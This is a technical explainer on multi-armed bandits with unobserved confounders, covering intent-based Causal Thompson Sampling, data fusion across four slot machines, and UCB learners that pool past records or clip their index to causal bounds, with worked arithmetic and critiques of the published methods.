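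The other two learners can reach zero regret per round, because knowing intent is as good as having full information in both games. In the Greedy Casino, a wrong choice adds an average of 0.30 to regret, so a regret of 11.03 corresponds to about 37 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, and 0.94 to about three. Luck in the payouts also affects these totals, and the standard deviation of regret across runs was between 15 and 18 for both learners in both games. In a comparison of single Greedy Casino runs, the causal learner would have lower regret only about two times in three, but over 1,000 repetitions its advantage is far too large to be chance.

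### Is it just a contextual bandit?

Most of the improvement comes from adding the intent as a context. In the Greedy Casino, this accounts for 139 of the 150 points by which regret falls between standard and Causal Thompson Sampling, or 93%. In Paradoxical Switching the share is 89%. Any contextual bandit algorithm can use a context in this way without reasoning about counterfactuals.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer wrote that if someone can measure the player's intent, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit. The reviewer also asked why only the causal learner was given the observational data, and suspected that the contextual learner would do at least as well with the same data.

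This seems a fair criticism of the experiment. The paper states that every learner starts with the observational distribution, but only the causal one uses it. A contextual learner could also enter the records in the two cells where they belong. Apart from the handicap, it would then be the same algorithm as Causal Thompson Sampling, so comparing the two would isolate the causal algorithm's own contribution. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

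Another reviewer worried that the payouts were too neatly matched to the method. The reviewer pointed out that a player in the Greedy Casino could redefine the arms as "follow my intuition" and "go against it", and an ordinary bandit algorithm would quickly learn to go against it. The same redefinition works in Paradoxical Switching, where following intuition earns 0.275 and opposing it earns 0.45. It would fail in a game where the player should follow one intent and oppose the other.

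The payouts also favour the causal learner because, in both games, the cells that the records can't fill have the higher rewards. A learner that starts with the other two cells filled has only the good options left to explore, so it loses almost no reward by exploring. In the door example, the unknown cells have the lower rewards, so the learner would have to press the button the demonstrator didn't intend, and usually fail, to confirm that following the demonstrator is best. The authors replied to complaints about toy data that they test a wide range of other payout tables in an appendix.

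The reviewer who suggested redefining the arms also asked what happens if intent is unrelated to the rewards. The learner then splits its trials between two rows with the same true values, so it needs about twice as many trials to reach the same accuracy. Standard Thompson sampling could safely use all the records. The reviewer expected the causal version to do slightly worse in this case, which would matter to someone who only suspects confounding.

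In their reply, the authors accepted the main point, that contextual bandit algorithms can solve the problem by treating intent as a context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, for using that distinction to bring in observational data correctly, and for combining the two in a working algorithm. They also said their method had an advantage over a purely contextual learner: with two actions, it needs a record only of the actions, not the intents. This is the shortcut that gave 0.45 above. It helps in learning the table, since old randomised trials rarely include intents, but a player who wants to apply the result still has to know their intent in each new round.

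The paper adds in a footnote that when there is confounding, not every variable is legitimate to condition on, and that telling which ones are requires knowing how the data arose. More recently, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee distinguish intent from ordinary context, such as a patient's age, which is present whether the learner observes or intervenes. Intent exists only as the output of the agent's natural decision process. A standard randomised trial bypasses that process, so its data don't include intent unless someone arranges to capture it.

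That answer explains why a designer might never think to include intent among the contexts, but it doesn't show that the learning problem changes once intent is included. Their own UCB version of the method runs a separate UCB learner for each intent, which is a standard way to handle a context with few values. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) also treats the agent's natural predilection as an input to the policy. The causal analysis adds a reason to record the intent and a rule for which cells the old records may fill, neither of which a contextual bandit algorithm supplies.

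### When can anyone observe an intent?

E[Y_2 | intent 1] is well defined even if no one can measure it. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) make this point about counterfactual actions in general. An action that makes sense mathematically may not be available in practice, so they require a statement of what the experimenter can physically do.

The reviewer who raised the contextual-bandit objection thought it was a strong assumption that a player's intent can be measured before they act. The authors disagreed, arguing that it is enough to interrupt any reasoning agent just before it acts, treat the choice it was about to make as its intent, and then let it deliberate. This seems reasonable for a gambler about to pull a lever. *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, a UCLA dissertation, reports that experiments with human subjects,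 as well as simulations, support the approach.

People may change their minds before acting, but Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the final choice before the action as the intent. A gambler who has learned always to switch machines may therefore begin to intend the switch. If they then go against that new intent, they end up back on the machine that habit would have chosen, and win 15% of the time. The table holds only for intents that arise in the same way as the choices in the records.

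A program that chooses machines from its own past results has no useful intent, because its planned choice is unrelated to the current gambler's state. To benefit from intent, it must work alongside a person, or another agent, whose impulses respond to the hidden factors. A self-driving car, for example, might do better if it knew what its human driver was about to do, but then it needs an attentive driver. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and they propose policies that consult the person for only a limited share of the time, such as 10% of the drive.

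In medicine, learning the intent may be easier than acting against it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, so there may be no data for cases where action and intent differ. It proposes using compliance instead, meaning whether patients took the treatment they were told to take. Compliance data is often already on file and gives a partial view of the hidden differences between patients.

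Forney and Bareinboim suggest collecting intents within randomised trials, without changing the trial itself. Before or after treatment, researchers show each participant's initial file to physicians who would normally prescribe, and ask what they would have chosen. The physicians must not know the assigned treatment, the outcome or one another's answers. The method relies on the file prompting the same choice as seeing the patient in person would. If physicians judge wealth by a patient's appearance, or give in to requests for an advertised drug, their answers from a file may not reflect those influences.

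A physician's intent can be useless on its own even when there is confounding. In an example from Forney and Bareinboim, two drugs each have a 70% recovery rate in a randomised trial. One physician chooses based on a combination of the patient's wealth and whether the patient requested a drug. Both factors affect recovery, but every cell of this physician's intent-by-action table is 0.70, so the intent doesn't help. Another physician chooses by wealth alone, and the best use of that physician's intent raises the recovery rate to 72.5%. The two intents together reveal both wealth and request, so a learner that sees both can reach 77.5%.

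The number of possible combinations of intents grows quickly with the number of physicians. Forney and Bareinboim therefore group physicians who would choose the same treatments for the same patients. They simulated ten physicians of two types and 10,000 patients. A learner that treated each physician's intent separately had a mean regret of 153.52, compared with 68.13 for one that learned the groups as it went along. When the second learner started with 20 well-chosen cases from an earlier trial that had recorded intents, its mean regret fell to 46.78.

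## Four slot machines: combining observed, randomised and intent-specific data

With two slot machines, a learner could fill the whole intent-by-action table from records of free choices and randomised trials, as long as it kept the two kinds of data separate. If there are more machines, it also has to try some combinations of intent and action itself. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) extends the Greedy Casino to four machines and shows how a learner can use observed, randomised and intent-specific data together.

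The machines, numbered 0 to 3, now all blink together or not at all. Sober gamblers play machine 0 when the machines are quiet and machine 1 when they blink. Drunk gamblers play machine 2 when the machines are quiet and machine 3 when they blink. The four cases are equally common, so a quarter of gamblers intend (are about to play, out of habit) each machine. The chances of winning are:

| Intended machine | Plays 0 | Plays 1 | Plays 2 | Plays 3 |
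|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Assigned at random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their habits play the machine they intend to play and win 20% of the time. When a state investigator assigns machines at random, gamblers win 40% of the time on each machine. A gambler who always played the machine after the intended one (going from 3 back to 0) would win 60% of the time. A bandit algorithm that ignores intent wins 40% of the time whichever machine it plays.

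This table is so regular that "play the next machine" could itself be an arm, much as a reviewer suggested for the two-machine game. A learner with four such arms would not need the table. The method of Forney and colleagues is also meant for payouts without such a pattern.

### One equation per machine

Suppose the investigator assigns many gamblers to machine x, and we sort them by the machine they had intended to play. Random assignment ignores intent, so a share P(i) of them had intent i, and that group wins at the rate E[Y_x | i]. The overall winning rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

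E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_i P(i) · E[Y_x | i]

For machine 0 this gives 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.40.

The equation also shows where each record belongs. As before, records of free choices go in the diagonal cells. They also help to estimate P(i), the frequency of each intent. A randomised trial with no recorded intent is evidence about the average of a whole column rather than any single cell. If the learner notes the intent and then chooses a machine, the result is a direct sample of one cell. Forney and colleagues prove that such samples estimate E[Y_x | i] for any number of actions.

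The observational records fill four of the sixteen cells. The randomised means supply four equations for the other twelve, so eight degrees of freedom remain. With K machines the number is K(K − 2), which is zero for two machines. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise state that, in general, passive observation and ordinary experiments together cannot determine the off-diagonal cells without further assumptions. But once the learner has sampled two of the three unknown cells in a column, that column's equation gives an estimate of the third. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim study the general problem of what else a learner can work out once it can sample some counterfactual quantities directly.

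Before its first play, the learner can infer that it should avoid the machine the gambler intends to play. By chance, a quarter of randomised trials put gamblers on their intended machine, where they win 20% of the time. Since the win rate across all randomised trials is 40%, gamblers in the remaining trials must win at a rate of (0.40 − 0.25 × 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.467. Choosing at random among the other three machines therefore wins more often than choosing at random among all four.

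Direct samples may be hard to collect when the intents are human. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) points out that once an algorithm makes the decisions, people have little reason to state their own preference or even to form one. It proposes letting people follow their own choices until the algorithm takes over, and using only the intents from that period.

### Calculating a cell from the rest of its column

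Forney and colleagues call their use of this equation cross-intent learning, because plays of a machine under some intents provide information about the same machine under another. For machine 0 and intent 3,

E[Y_0 | intent 3] = (0.40 − 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 0.60

Here the 0.40 comes from the investigator's trials, the 0.20 from records of free choices, and the 0.30 and 0.50 from the learner's own plays.

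If the learner first averages the observed mean for machine 0 into the randomised one, using 1,000 records of each kind, the pooled mean is 0.30, and the same calculation gives (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.20. The best machine for this gambler then looks as bad as the one they were about to play. For machine 0 and intent 1, where the true value is 0.30, the same mistake gives −0.10, which is impossible because a probability cannot be negative.

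An error in the randomised mean is four times as large in the result, because the formula divides by 0.25. If the randomised mean is off by 0.02, the calculated cell is off by 0.08. For an intent that only 5% of gamblers have, the error would be twenty times as large. Errors in the other three cells are not magnified, since the formula multiplies them by 0.25 before dividing by 0.25, but their variances add up. With equally common intents and independent errors, the variance of the calculated cell is

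16 · Var(randomised mean) + the sum of the variances of the other three cells

Suppose the learner has 1,000 observed and 1,000 randomised plays of each machine and has played each off-diagonal cell 50 times itself. The calculated value for machine 0 and intent 3 then has a standard error of 0.115, compared with 0.069 from the 50 direct plays of that cell. The calculation therefore adds about as much information as 18 extra plays of the cell. Unlimited randomised trials would raise this only to about 26, because two of the other cells used in the calculation would still have only 50 plays each.

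The sources must also describe the same population with the same habits. If the investigator had recruited only sober gamblers, machine 0 would have paid out (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25 in the trial, and the formula would have given zero for a cell whose true value is 0.60.

### What the cross-arm estimate adds

Forney and colleagues also estimate a cell from plays of other machines under the same intent. The equations for any two machines contain the same P(i), so they solve both for it and set the results equal. To estimate machine 0 under intent 3 with the help of machine 1, the learner calculates

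(0.40 − 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) × 0.50 / (0.40 − 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30)) = 0.15 × 0.50 / 0.125 = 0.60

The 0.50 is the learner's direct estimate for machine 1 under intent 3. They call this cross-arm learning.

It provides less new information than it appears to. Dividing 0.15 by 0.25 gives the cross-intent estimate for machine 0, and dividing 0.125 by 0.25 gives the cross-intent estimate for machine 1. The formula is therefore

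cross-arm estimate for machine 0 = cross-intent estimate for machine 0 × (direct estimate for machine 1 / cross-intent estimate for machine 1)

The fraction compares two estimates of the same quantity, so its true value is 1. When it differs from 1, the cause is usually sampling error in the data on machine 1, which has no bearing on machine 0. The fraction could partly correct an error in the intent shares, since that would affect both machines, but a learner with many observational records can estimate those shares accurately.

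Forney and colleagues calculate a cross-arm estimate from each of the other machines and average them, giving more weight to machines whose direct estimate under this intent has a smaller variance. In the example with 50 plays per cell, about 93% of the weight goes to machine 3, because its cell for intent 3 is on the diagonal, where the learner has 1,000 observational records. But the divisor for machine 3 is 0.40 − 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.033. The estimated divisor could easily be close to zero, which would make the cross-arm estimate enormous. The weights do not account for this uncertainty, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the direct estimate.

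### Is the weighting justified?

The learner now has three estimates for each cell of interest: the direct sample, the cross-intent estimate and the cross-arm estimate. Forney and colleagues combine them by inverse-variance weighting. They divide each estimate by its variance, add the results and divide by the sum of the inverse variances. If the estimates are unbiased and independent and their variances are correct, this gives the weighted average with the smallest variance.

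The variances are not correct here. For the cross-intent estimate, Forney and colleagues use the average of the variances of the other three cells, when the variance is actually their sum plus 16 times that of the randomised mean. In the example they would use 0.0031 instead of 0.0132. The effect is already visible when the learner merges only the direct and cross-intent estimates:

| Method | Weight on cross-intent estimate | Standard error |
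|---|---|---|
| Direct sample only | 0 | 0.069 |
| Weights from the correct variances | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Weights from the averaged variance | 0.61 | 0.075 |

With the averaged variance, merging gives a less precise estimate than the direct sample alone. With unlimited randomised trials, the merged estimate's standard error would fall to 0.065, slightly better than direct sampling. When the cross-arm estimate is included, the direct sample gets only about a quarter of the weight. The harm should fade for machines the learner plays often, because the variance of their direct samples shrinks and those samples get more weight.

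The estimates are also not independent, because the cross-arm estimate contains the cross-intent estimate as a factor. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) shows that if the correlation between two estimates exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger, the best combination gives the less precise estimate a negative weight and so lies outside the range between them. To a first approximation, the error of the cross-arm estimate is the cross-intent error plus independent noise. The correlation between the two estimates then equals that ratio, so the best weight for the cross-arm estimate is zero. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) measures the benefit of combining two estimates by how far the combined standard error falls below that of the better one, and here the reduction would be zero.

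Counting shared data twice is not necessarily a large problem in itself. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) gives a similar case with three estimates, where two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. The best weights reduce the variance by 8.7% compared with equal weights, but finding them requires the covariances between the estimates as well as their variances. In the casino, the understated variance of the cross-intent estimate is a larger problem than the double counting.

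Chance also affects the weights, because the learner computes them from the same plays as the estimates. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) warns that such weights can bias an average even when each estimate is unbiased. With a uniform prior, a cell with three wins in three plays has a variance of 0.027, while one with two wins in three has 0.040, so the luckier cell gets 1.5 times the weight.

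A simpler method would drop the cross-arm estimate and combine the direct and cross-intent estimates using the correct variances. These two estimates rely on different plays, so inverse-variance weighting is reasonable.

### The simulations

Forney and colleagues test their method in a Thompson sampling learner. In each round, the learner takes a random draw for each machine under the current intent, combines it with the two calculated estimates, and plays the machine with the highest result. They compare it mainly with the earlier method, Causal Thompson Sampling, which has no randomised data.

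Each learner ran for 3,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The other game is a four-machine version of Paradoxical Switching. One machine wins 50% of the time in randomised trials, more than any other, but it is the best choice only for gamblers who already intended to play it.

| Game | Mean regret, earlier method | Mean regret, combined data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
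| Greedy Casino | 65.04 | 42.23 | 35% |
| Paradoxical Switching | 64.70 | 36.91 | 43% |

In the Greedy Casino, a learner that ignored intent would lose 0.20 per round, or 600 in total, relative to an oracle that knows the gambler's state. Using intent and the observational records avoids about 535 of that loss, and the new method avoids another 23. The differences between the two methods are far too large to be due to chance, but individual runs vary a lot. Judging from the reported test statistics, the new method would do better in about two of every three comparisons of single runs in the Greedy Casino and three of every four in Paradoxical Switching.

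Only the new learner received the randomised data, so these comparisons can't separate the value of the extra data from the value of the merging method. A learner given the same data but using only the direct and cross-intent estimates, with correct variances, might do even better.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) separates some of these effects by simulating the two-machine Greedy Casino again, with 1,000 rounds and 500 repetitions.

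| Learner | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without intent | 150.00 |
| Thompson sampling with intent as context | 11.04 |
| Intent and the handicap | 6.23 |
| Intent and observational records | 1.68 |
| Intent, records and handicap (Causal Thompson Sampling) | 1.21 |
| The same, with randomised means added | 0.19 |

The records account for most of the causal learner's advantage, as a reviewer of the original two-machine paper suspected. The records alone cut regret from 11.04 to 1.68, and the handicap then removes only another 0.47. Adding the randomised means lowers regret to 0.19, because the learner can then calculate the missing cells before it starts to play.

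## Past records fed to a UCB learner: pooling them or deriving bounds from them

The casino learner could use records of free choices because it also saw what each gambler intended to play. Most learners see only another agent's actions and rewards before starting their own trials. They can ignore these records, pool them with the trials, or use them only to derive bounds that hold whatever the hidden confounder was. Bareinboim and colleagues compare these options for a UCB learner in the clinic whose doctors choose treatments by age.

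### Two clinics with the same files

As before, ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and doctors give treatment 0 only to patients aged 0.8 or older. Treatment 0 works below age 0.4, and treatment 1 works below age 0.4 − D. The gap D was 0.1 earlier, but it can take any value between 0 and 0.4.

| | Share of records | Mean when seen | Mean when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
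| Treatment 1 | 0.80 | 0.5 − 1.25D | 0.4 − D |

Treatment 0 looks useless because the doctors give it only to people too old to recover. The patients who recover make up 0.4 − D of all patients, and all of them are among the 80% who get treatment 1, so the recorded success rate of treatment 1 is (0.4 − D)/0.8 = 0.5 − 1.25D.

Bareinboim and colleagues then describe a second environment, which we can picture as another clinic whose doctors give treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients. Treatment 0 never works, and treatment 1 works with probability 0.5 − 1.25D. This clinic's files have the same treatment shares and success rates as the first clinic's, but nothing confounds them, so the imposed means equal the recorded ones. With D = 0.1, treatment 0 is better by 0.1 in the first clinic, and treatment 1 is better by 0.375 in the second.

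Any given set of files is as likely to come from one clinic as from the other. A method of analysis that recommends treatment 0 with probability q from the first clinic's files must therefore do the same in the second clinic, where treatment 0 is the wrong answer. In technical terms, E[Y | do(x)] is not identifiable from the records. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove the same point with a different pair of environments. Both arms win 90% of the time in the records of each environment, but when someone imposes the choice of arm, they win 18% and 82% of the time in one environment and 90% each in the other.

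### What pooling does to the index

Let m be the number of trials the learner has made of an arm, k the number of successes in them, and t the current round. The standard UCB index for the arm is

k/m + √(2 ln t / m)

Now suppose the records contain n plays of the same arm, with s successes. The pooled version, which Bareinboim and colleagues call UCB-minus, uses

(s + k)/(n + m) + √(2 ln t / (n + m))

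Pooling past records into a UCB learner is a good idea when the records are not confounded. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) proves that UCB with sound past data is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has substantially better worst-case regret. Confounded records shift the learner's estimate of an action's average reward and shrink the confidence margin that would otherwise make the learner test that action.

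Take 5,000 records and D = 0.1. About 1,000 of the records are of treatment 0, with no recoveries, and 4,000 are of treatment 1, with 1,500 recoveries. A UCB learner without records would try both treatments at once. UCB-minus starts with an index near 0 for treatment 0 and near 0.375 for treatment 1, so it gives treatment 1. After 10,000 rounds of this, the indices are on average:

| | Pooled mean | Margin | Index | True mean |
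|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0, never tried | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1, tried 10,000 times | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

An upper confidence bound should lie above the true mean with high probability, but for treatment 0 it lies 0.26 below. The confidence margin grows only with the square root of ln t, where t is the number of rounds. The learner won't try treatment 0 until the margin reaches about 0.30, which requires ln t to reach 45 and so takes more than 10^19 rounds.

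Trying treatment 0 would correct its average only slowly. After m trials the pooled mean is 0.4m/(1,000 + m), so it takes 3,000 trials to reach 0.3, the true mean of the worse treatment. If the clinic overrode the index and alternated between the treatments, the pooled means would become equal, at 0.33, after 5,000 trials of each.

The shrunken margin causes much of the harm here. If the learner kept the pooled average but calculated the margin from its own trials alone, it would try treatment 0 about 200 times in 10,000 rounds. This is still poor compared with plain UCB, which would try it about 9,100 times, but the learner would do some exploring.

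Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this case with 5,000 records and 10,000 rounds. Plain UCB found the better treatment, while UCB-minus had far higher regret and its estimates favoured treatment 1. They write that the bias was not fully corrected until the end of the run, but by the arithmetic above, the index as they define it would still not have corrected it by then. A learner that never tries treatment 0 has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, compared with roughly 90 for plain UCB.

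### Bounds that hold under any confounding

The records are still worth something. Divide all patients into those whom the doctors gave treatment x and those who got something else. As before, Y_x is the reward a patient would yield under x. The mean reward if everyone received x is a weighted average over the two groups:

E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) · E[Y_x | got x] + (1 − P(x)) · E[Y_x | got something else]

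The records supply P(x) and the first group's mean, which is E[Y | x], because those patients did receive x. Nobody saw how the second group would have done under x, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the second group's mean does too. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives

P(x) · E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) · E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x)

These are the natural bounds, which Bareinboim and colleagues credit to Manski (1990). They hold for any confounder, provided that the records are a fair sample of the population the learner will face.

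| | Lower limit | Upper limit | With D = 0.1 | With D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 − D | 0.6 − D | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The true success rates in both clinics fall within these limits. In the second clinic, the rate for treatment 0 equals the lower limit, because treatment 0 would have failed for every patient who got treatment 1. Narrowing the limits requires more data or assumptions, because for each value between them, some environment with that value would have produced the same records.

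If the clinic with D = 0.1 had to choose one treatment permanently without any trials, the bounds would not help it reduce its worst-case loss, because either treatment could turn out to be worse than the other by as much as 0.5.

The interval's width is 1 − P(x), so it depends only on how often the earlier agent chose x. The widths for K arms therefore add up to K − 1, as Azizi, Boeken and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders*. With two arms, a narrow interval for one means a wide interval for the other.

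For rewards of 0 or 1, the upper limit can also be written as

1 − (share of all records in which the agent chose x and failed)

This form shows that no arm's upper limit is below the logged reward, because failures on x can't outnumber all failures. If the earlier agent earned at least as much as the best single arm would, the upper limits can't show that any arm is inferior. The records of a skilled agent are therefore the least helpful for ruling out arms. In the door problem, the demonstrator succeeds 78% of the time and the better button only 60%. The upper limit for the worse button is 94%, which is too high to rule it out.

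One set of records also cannot rule out an arm before any trials, because that would require one arm's upper limit to be below another arm's lower limit. The upper limit for arm x is at least 1 − P(x), the share of records with other arms. Any other arm's lower limit is at most that arm's own share of the records, which cannot exceed 1 − P(x).

### Clipping the index

The learner can still use the bounds during its trials. UCB-plus, the third learner that Bareinboim and colleagues test, calculates the standard index from its own trials alone and then forces the result into the natural bounds. If l and r are the lower and upper limits for an arm, the clipped index is

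min( max( UCB, l ), r )

Clipping keeps an arm's upper confidence bound from rising above r, the highest mean reward consistent with the records, and keeps a run of low rewards from pushing it below l, the lowest.

Let μ* be the best arm's imposed mean, and let Δ be the amount by which an inferior arm falls short of it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB-plus after T rounds is at most

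8 · Σ (ln T / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ

The first sum covers only the inferior arms whose upper limit r is at least μ*, and the second covers all inferior arms. In the guarantee for plain UCB, both sums cover all inferior arms, so the guarantee for UCB-plus is never worse.

An arm drops out of the first sum when its upper limit is below μ*. Its clipped index is then always below μ*, so the learner can choose it only in a round where the best arm's index is also below μ*, which means the best arm's confidence bound has failed. These failures become rare quickly enough that their expected total over all rounds is finite. Clipping doesn't make them more likely, because the best arm's upper limit is at least μ*.

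In the clinic, μ* is 0.4 and the upper limit for treatment 1 is 0.6 − D, so the switch comes at D = 0.2. With D = 0.3, the limit is 0.3. Treatment 0 starts with a clipped index of 0.8, which falls towards 0.4 as trials accumulate but should stay above 0.3. For 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees a regret of at most 1.3, compared with 247 for plain UCB. With D = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the guarantee is 737 for both learners. The simulations showed the same pattern. With D = 0.3, UCB-plus settled on treatment 0 almost immediately, and with D = 0.1, it performed almost the same as plain UCB.

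With D = 0.1, the bounds change the learner's behaviour only by postponing its mistakes. Ignoring chance variation, UCB-plus gives treatment 0 to about the first 1,460 patients, until that treatment's index falls to 0.5. It then has to explore treatment 1. By about round 1,900 it has given treatment 1 about 380 times, as often as plain UCB has by then, and after that the two learners behave alike.

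The switch at D = 0.2 holds only in the long run. By the same arithmetic, the index for treatment 0 is still about 0.44 after 10,000 trials, so in a run of that length the limit keeps the learner from trying treatment 1 whenever D is above roughly 0.16. With D = 0.19, the learner would first try treatment 1 after about 250,000 rounds.

### The original version and its simulations

The method comes from Zhang and Bareinboim's 2017 paper, which clips a more refined index called kl-UCB. For rewards of 0 or 1, an arm's kl-UCB index is the highest true mean under which its results would not be too surprising. The clipped algorithm, B-kl-UCB, first discards any arm whose upper limit is below another arm's lower limit, then caps each remaining arm's index at its upper limit.

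Zhang and Bareinboim prove limits on how often this learner plays an inferior arm in T rounds:

| Upper limit of the inferior arm | Expected number of plays |
|---|---|
| Below another arm's lower limit | 0 |
| Below μ*, but not below any lower limit | at most 4 + 4e · ln ln T |
| μ* or more | about ln T / KL |

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the inferior arm's success rate from μ*. For 5,000 rounds, the middle row comes to about 27 plays. This number grows very slowly with T, whereas the later UCB-plus theorem has a constant, because kl-UCB uses narrower margins that fail a little more often. They also prove that no learner that performs reasonably in every bandit problem with such rewards can improve on the last row. If an arm's upper limit is above μ*, the arm might be the best one, and the learner can only find out by trying it.

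Their main simulation is small enough to check by hand. A hidden factor is 0 in 30% of rounds and 1 in the rest, and the earlier agent always plays the arm with the same number. Zhang and Bareinboim give these chances of winning in their technical report:

| | Factor 0 | Factor 1 | Mean when seen | Mean when imposed | Natural bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.03 to 0.73 |
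| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.51 |

(The conference paper prints 0.76 instead of 0.73, but the widths would then add up to 1.03, which is impossible for two arms.) The records favour arm 1, but its upper limit of 0.51 is below arm 0's true mean of 0.66, so the clipped learner should rarely play arm 1.

In the first of two further tasks, the earlier agent randomised a nudge that affected the reward only through the choice of arm, such as a letter recommending a treatment. In the second, the learner could control only the nudge, while the earlier data came from imposing the arms directly. Each learner had 5,000 records and 5,000 rounds, and the regrets are averages over 200 runs.

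| Task | Learner | With bounds | No records | Records pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choices | kl-UCB | 0.47 | 17.97 | 1,499.70 |
| Free choices | Thompson sampling | 1.14 | 8.14 | 1,499.99 |
| Randomised nudge | kl-UCB | 0.00 | 25.94 | 799.84 |
| Randomised nudge | Thompson sampling | 0.00 | 10.70 | 800.00 |
| Learner controls only the nudge | kl-UCB | 23.70 | 22.51 | 999.80 |
| Learner controls only the nudge | Thompson sampling | 10.05 | 10.40 | 1,000.00 |

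In the first task, a learner could lose at most 5,000 × 0.30 = 1,500, so the pooled learners played the wrong arm in practically every round. Their own trials made the error worse because arm 1 wins 36% of the time when imposed but only 30% in the records. Every batch of trials therefore raised the arm's average and made the learners more confident in it.

The Thompson sampling version draws a value for each arm as usual, but draws again whenever the value is outside the bounds. In the last task, both arms had the same estimated bounds, 0 to 0.61, so there was nothing to gain from using them. The small differences between the learners with and without bounds look like chance.

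### Narrower bounds from more sources

With a randomised nudge, the learner needed no trials. This is never possible with a single set of free choices. The hidden factor in this task is 1 in 80% of rounds. Under one nudge, the agent plays the arm that matches the factor, so it plays arm 1 in 80% of rounds. It wins 90% of those, so arm 1's lower limit is 0.72. Under the opposite nudge, it plays arm 0 in the 80% of rounds where the factor is 1, and fails in half of them. Failures on arm 0 therefore make up 40% of the records, so its upper limit is 0.60. Because arm 1's lower limit is above arm 0's upper limit, the records are enough to show that arm 1 is better.

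Each nudge acts like a separate behaviour policy applied to the same population, and the true mean must lie within the bounds from both. Azizi and colleagues prove that the same holds for records from any number of behaviour policies. The learner takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each arm. The combined interval can be very narrow if each policy concentrates on a different arm. But some of those policies must then have used bad arms most of the time, which meant worse outcomes for the people they were applied to.

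Azizi and colleagues also extend the method to problems where actions affect later situations, as long as the hidden confounder is drawn afresh at each step. They use the records to bound both the rewards and the probability of each next situation. In three simulated tasks, a learner with these bounds had lower regret than one without them, mostly because it did better in the first few episodes. Adding records from a second policy helped considerably. They ran only five random seeds per task, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

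In another sequential task, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) compares a learner that starts from bounds with one that treats confounded records as its own trials. After 250 episodes, the learner with bounds had less than half the regret of one that started without past records, while the learner that pooled the records had more than ten times as much.

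Knowing the confounder's distribution can also tighten the bounds. Gong, You and Zhang (2023), in *Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds*, note that we often know this distribution even when the records omit the factor itself, such as sex or blood type. Suppose that sex were the only confounder in Zhang and Bareinboim's first task, and that the population were evenly split. The recorded plays of arm 0 won 10% of the time. One sex could be almost absent from those plays, so its success rate could be anything, but the other's would then have to be about 10%. Arm 0's upper limit would fall from 0.73 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Unlike the natural bounds, this limit assumes that sex is the only confounder, and a second hidden one could push the true mean above 0.55.

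Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, assume instead that rewards are a linear function of the context and that the records omit part of that context. They prove that, under these assumptions, confounded records improve the regret guarantee. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use the clipped index with data from other populations, such as patients in another city. Their method needs a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between the populations, so that the learner carries over only what the populations share.

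### When the bounds themselves are wrong

The regret theorem treats the bounds as exact, but the learner has to estimate them. Gong and colleagues criticize earlier work for often neglecting the estimation error. Bareinboim and colleagues let the bounds override the learner's own trials whenever the two conflict, arguing that records are usually plentiful and trials expensive.

If the estimated upper limit for an inferior arm is too high, the learner loses some of the benefit, but if the limit for the best arm is too low, the learner may never recover. Suppose the best arm's true mean and its upper limit are both 0.50, and the other arm's mean is 0.45. With 100 records, the estimated limit for the best arm is below 0.45 in about one data set in seven. The learner then caps the best arm below 0.45 permanently, regardless of later trial results, so it plays the other arm in nearly every round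 and loses an average of 0.05 each time.

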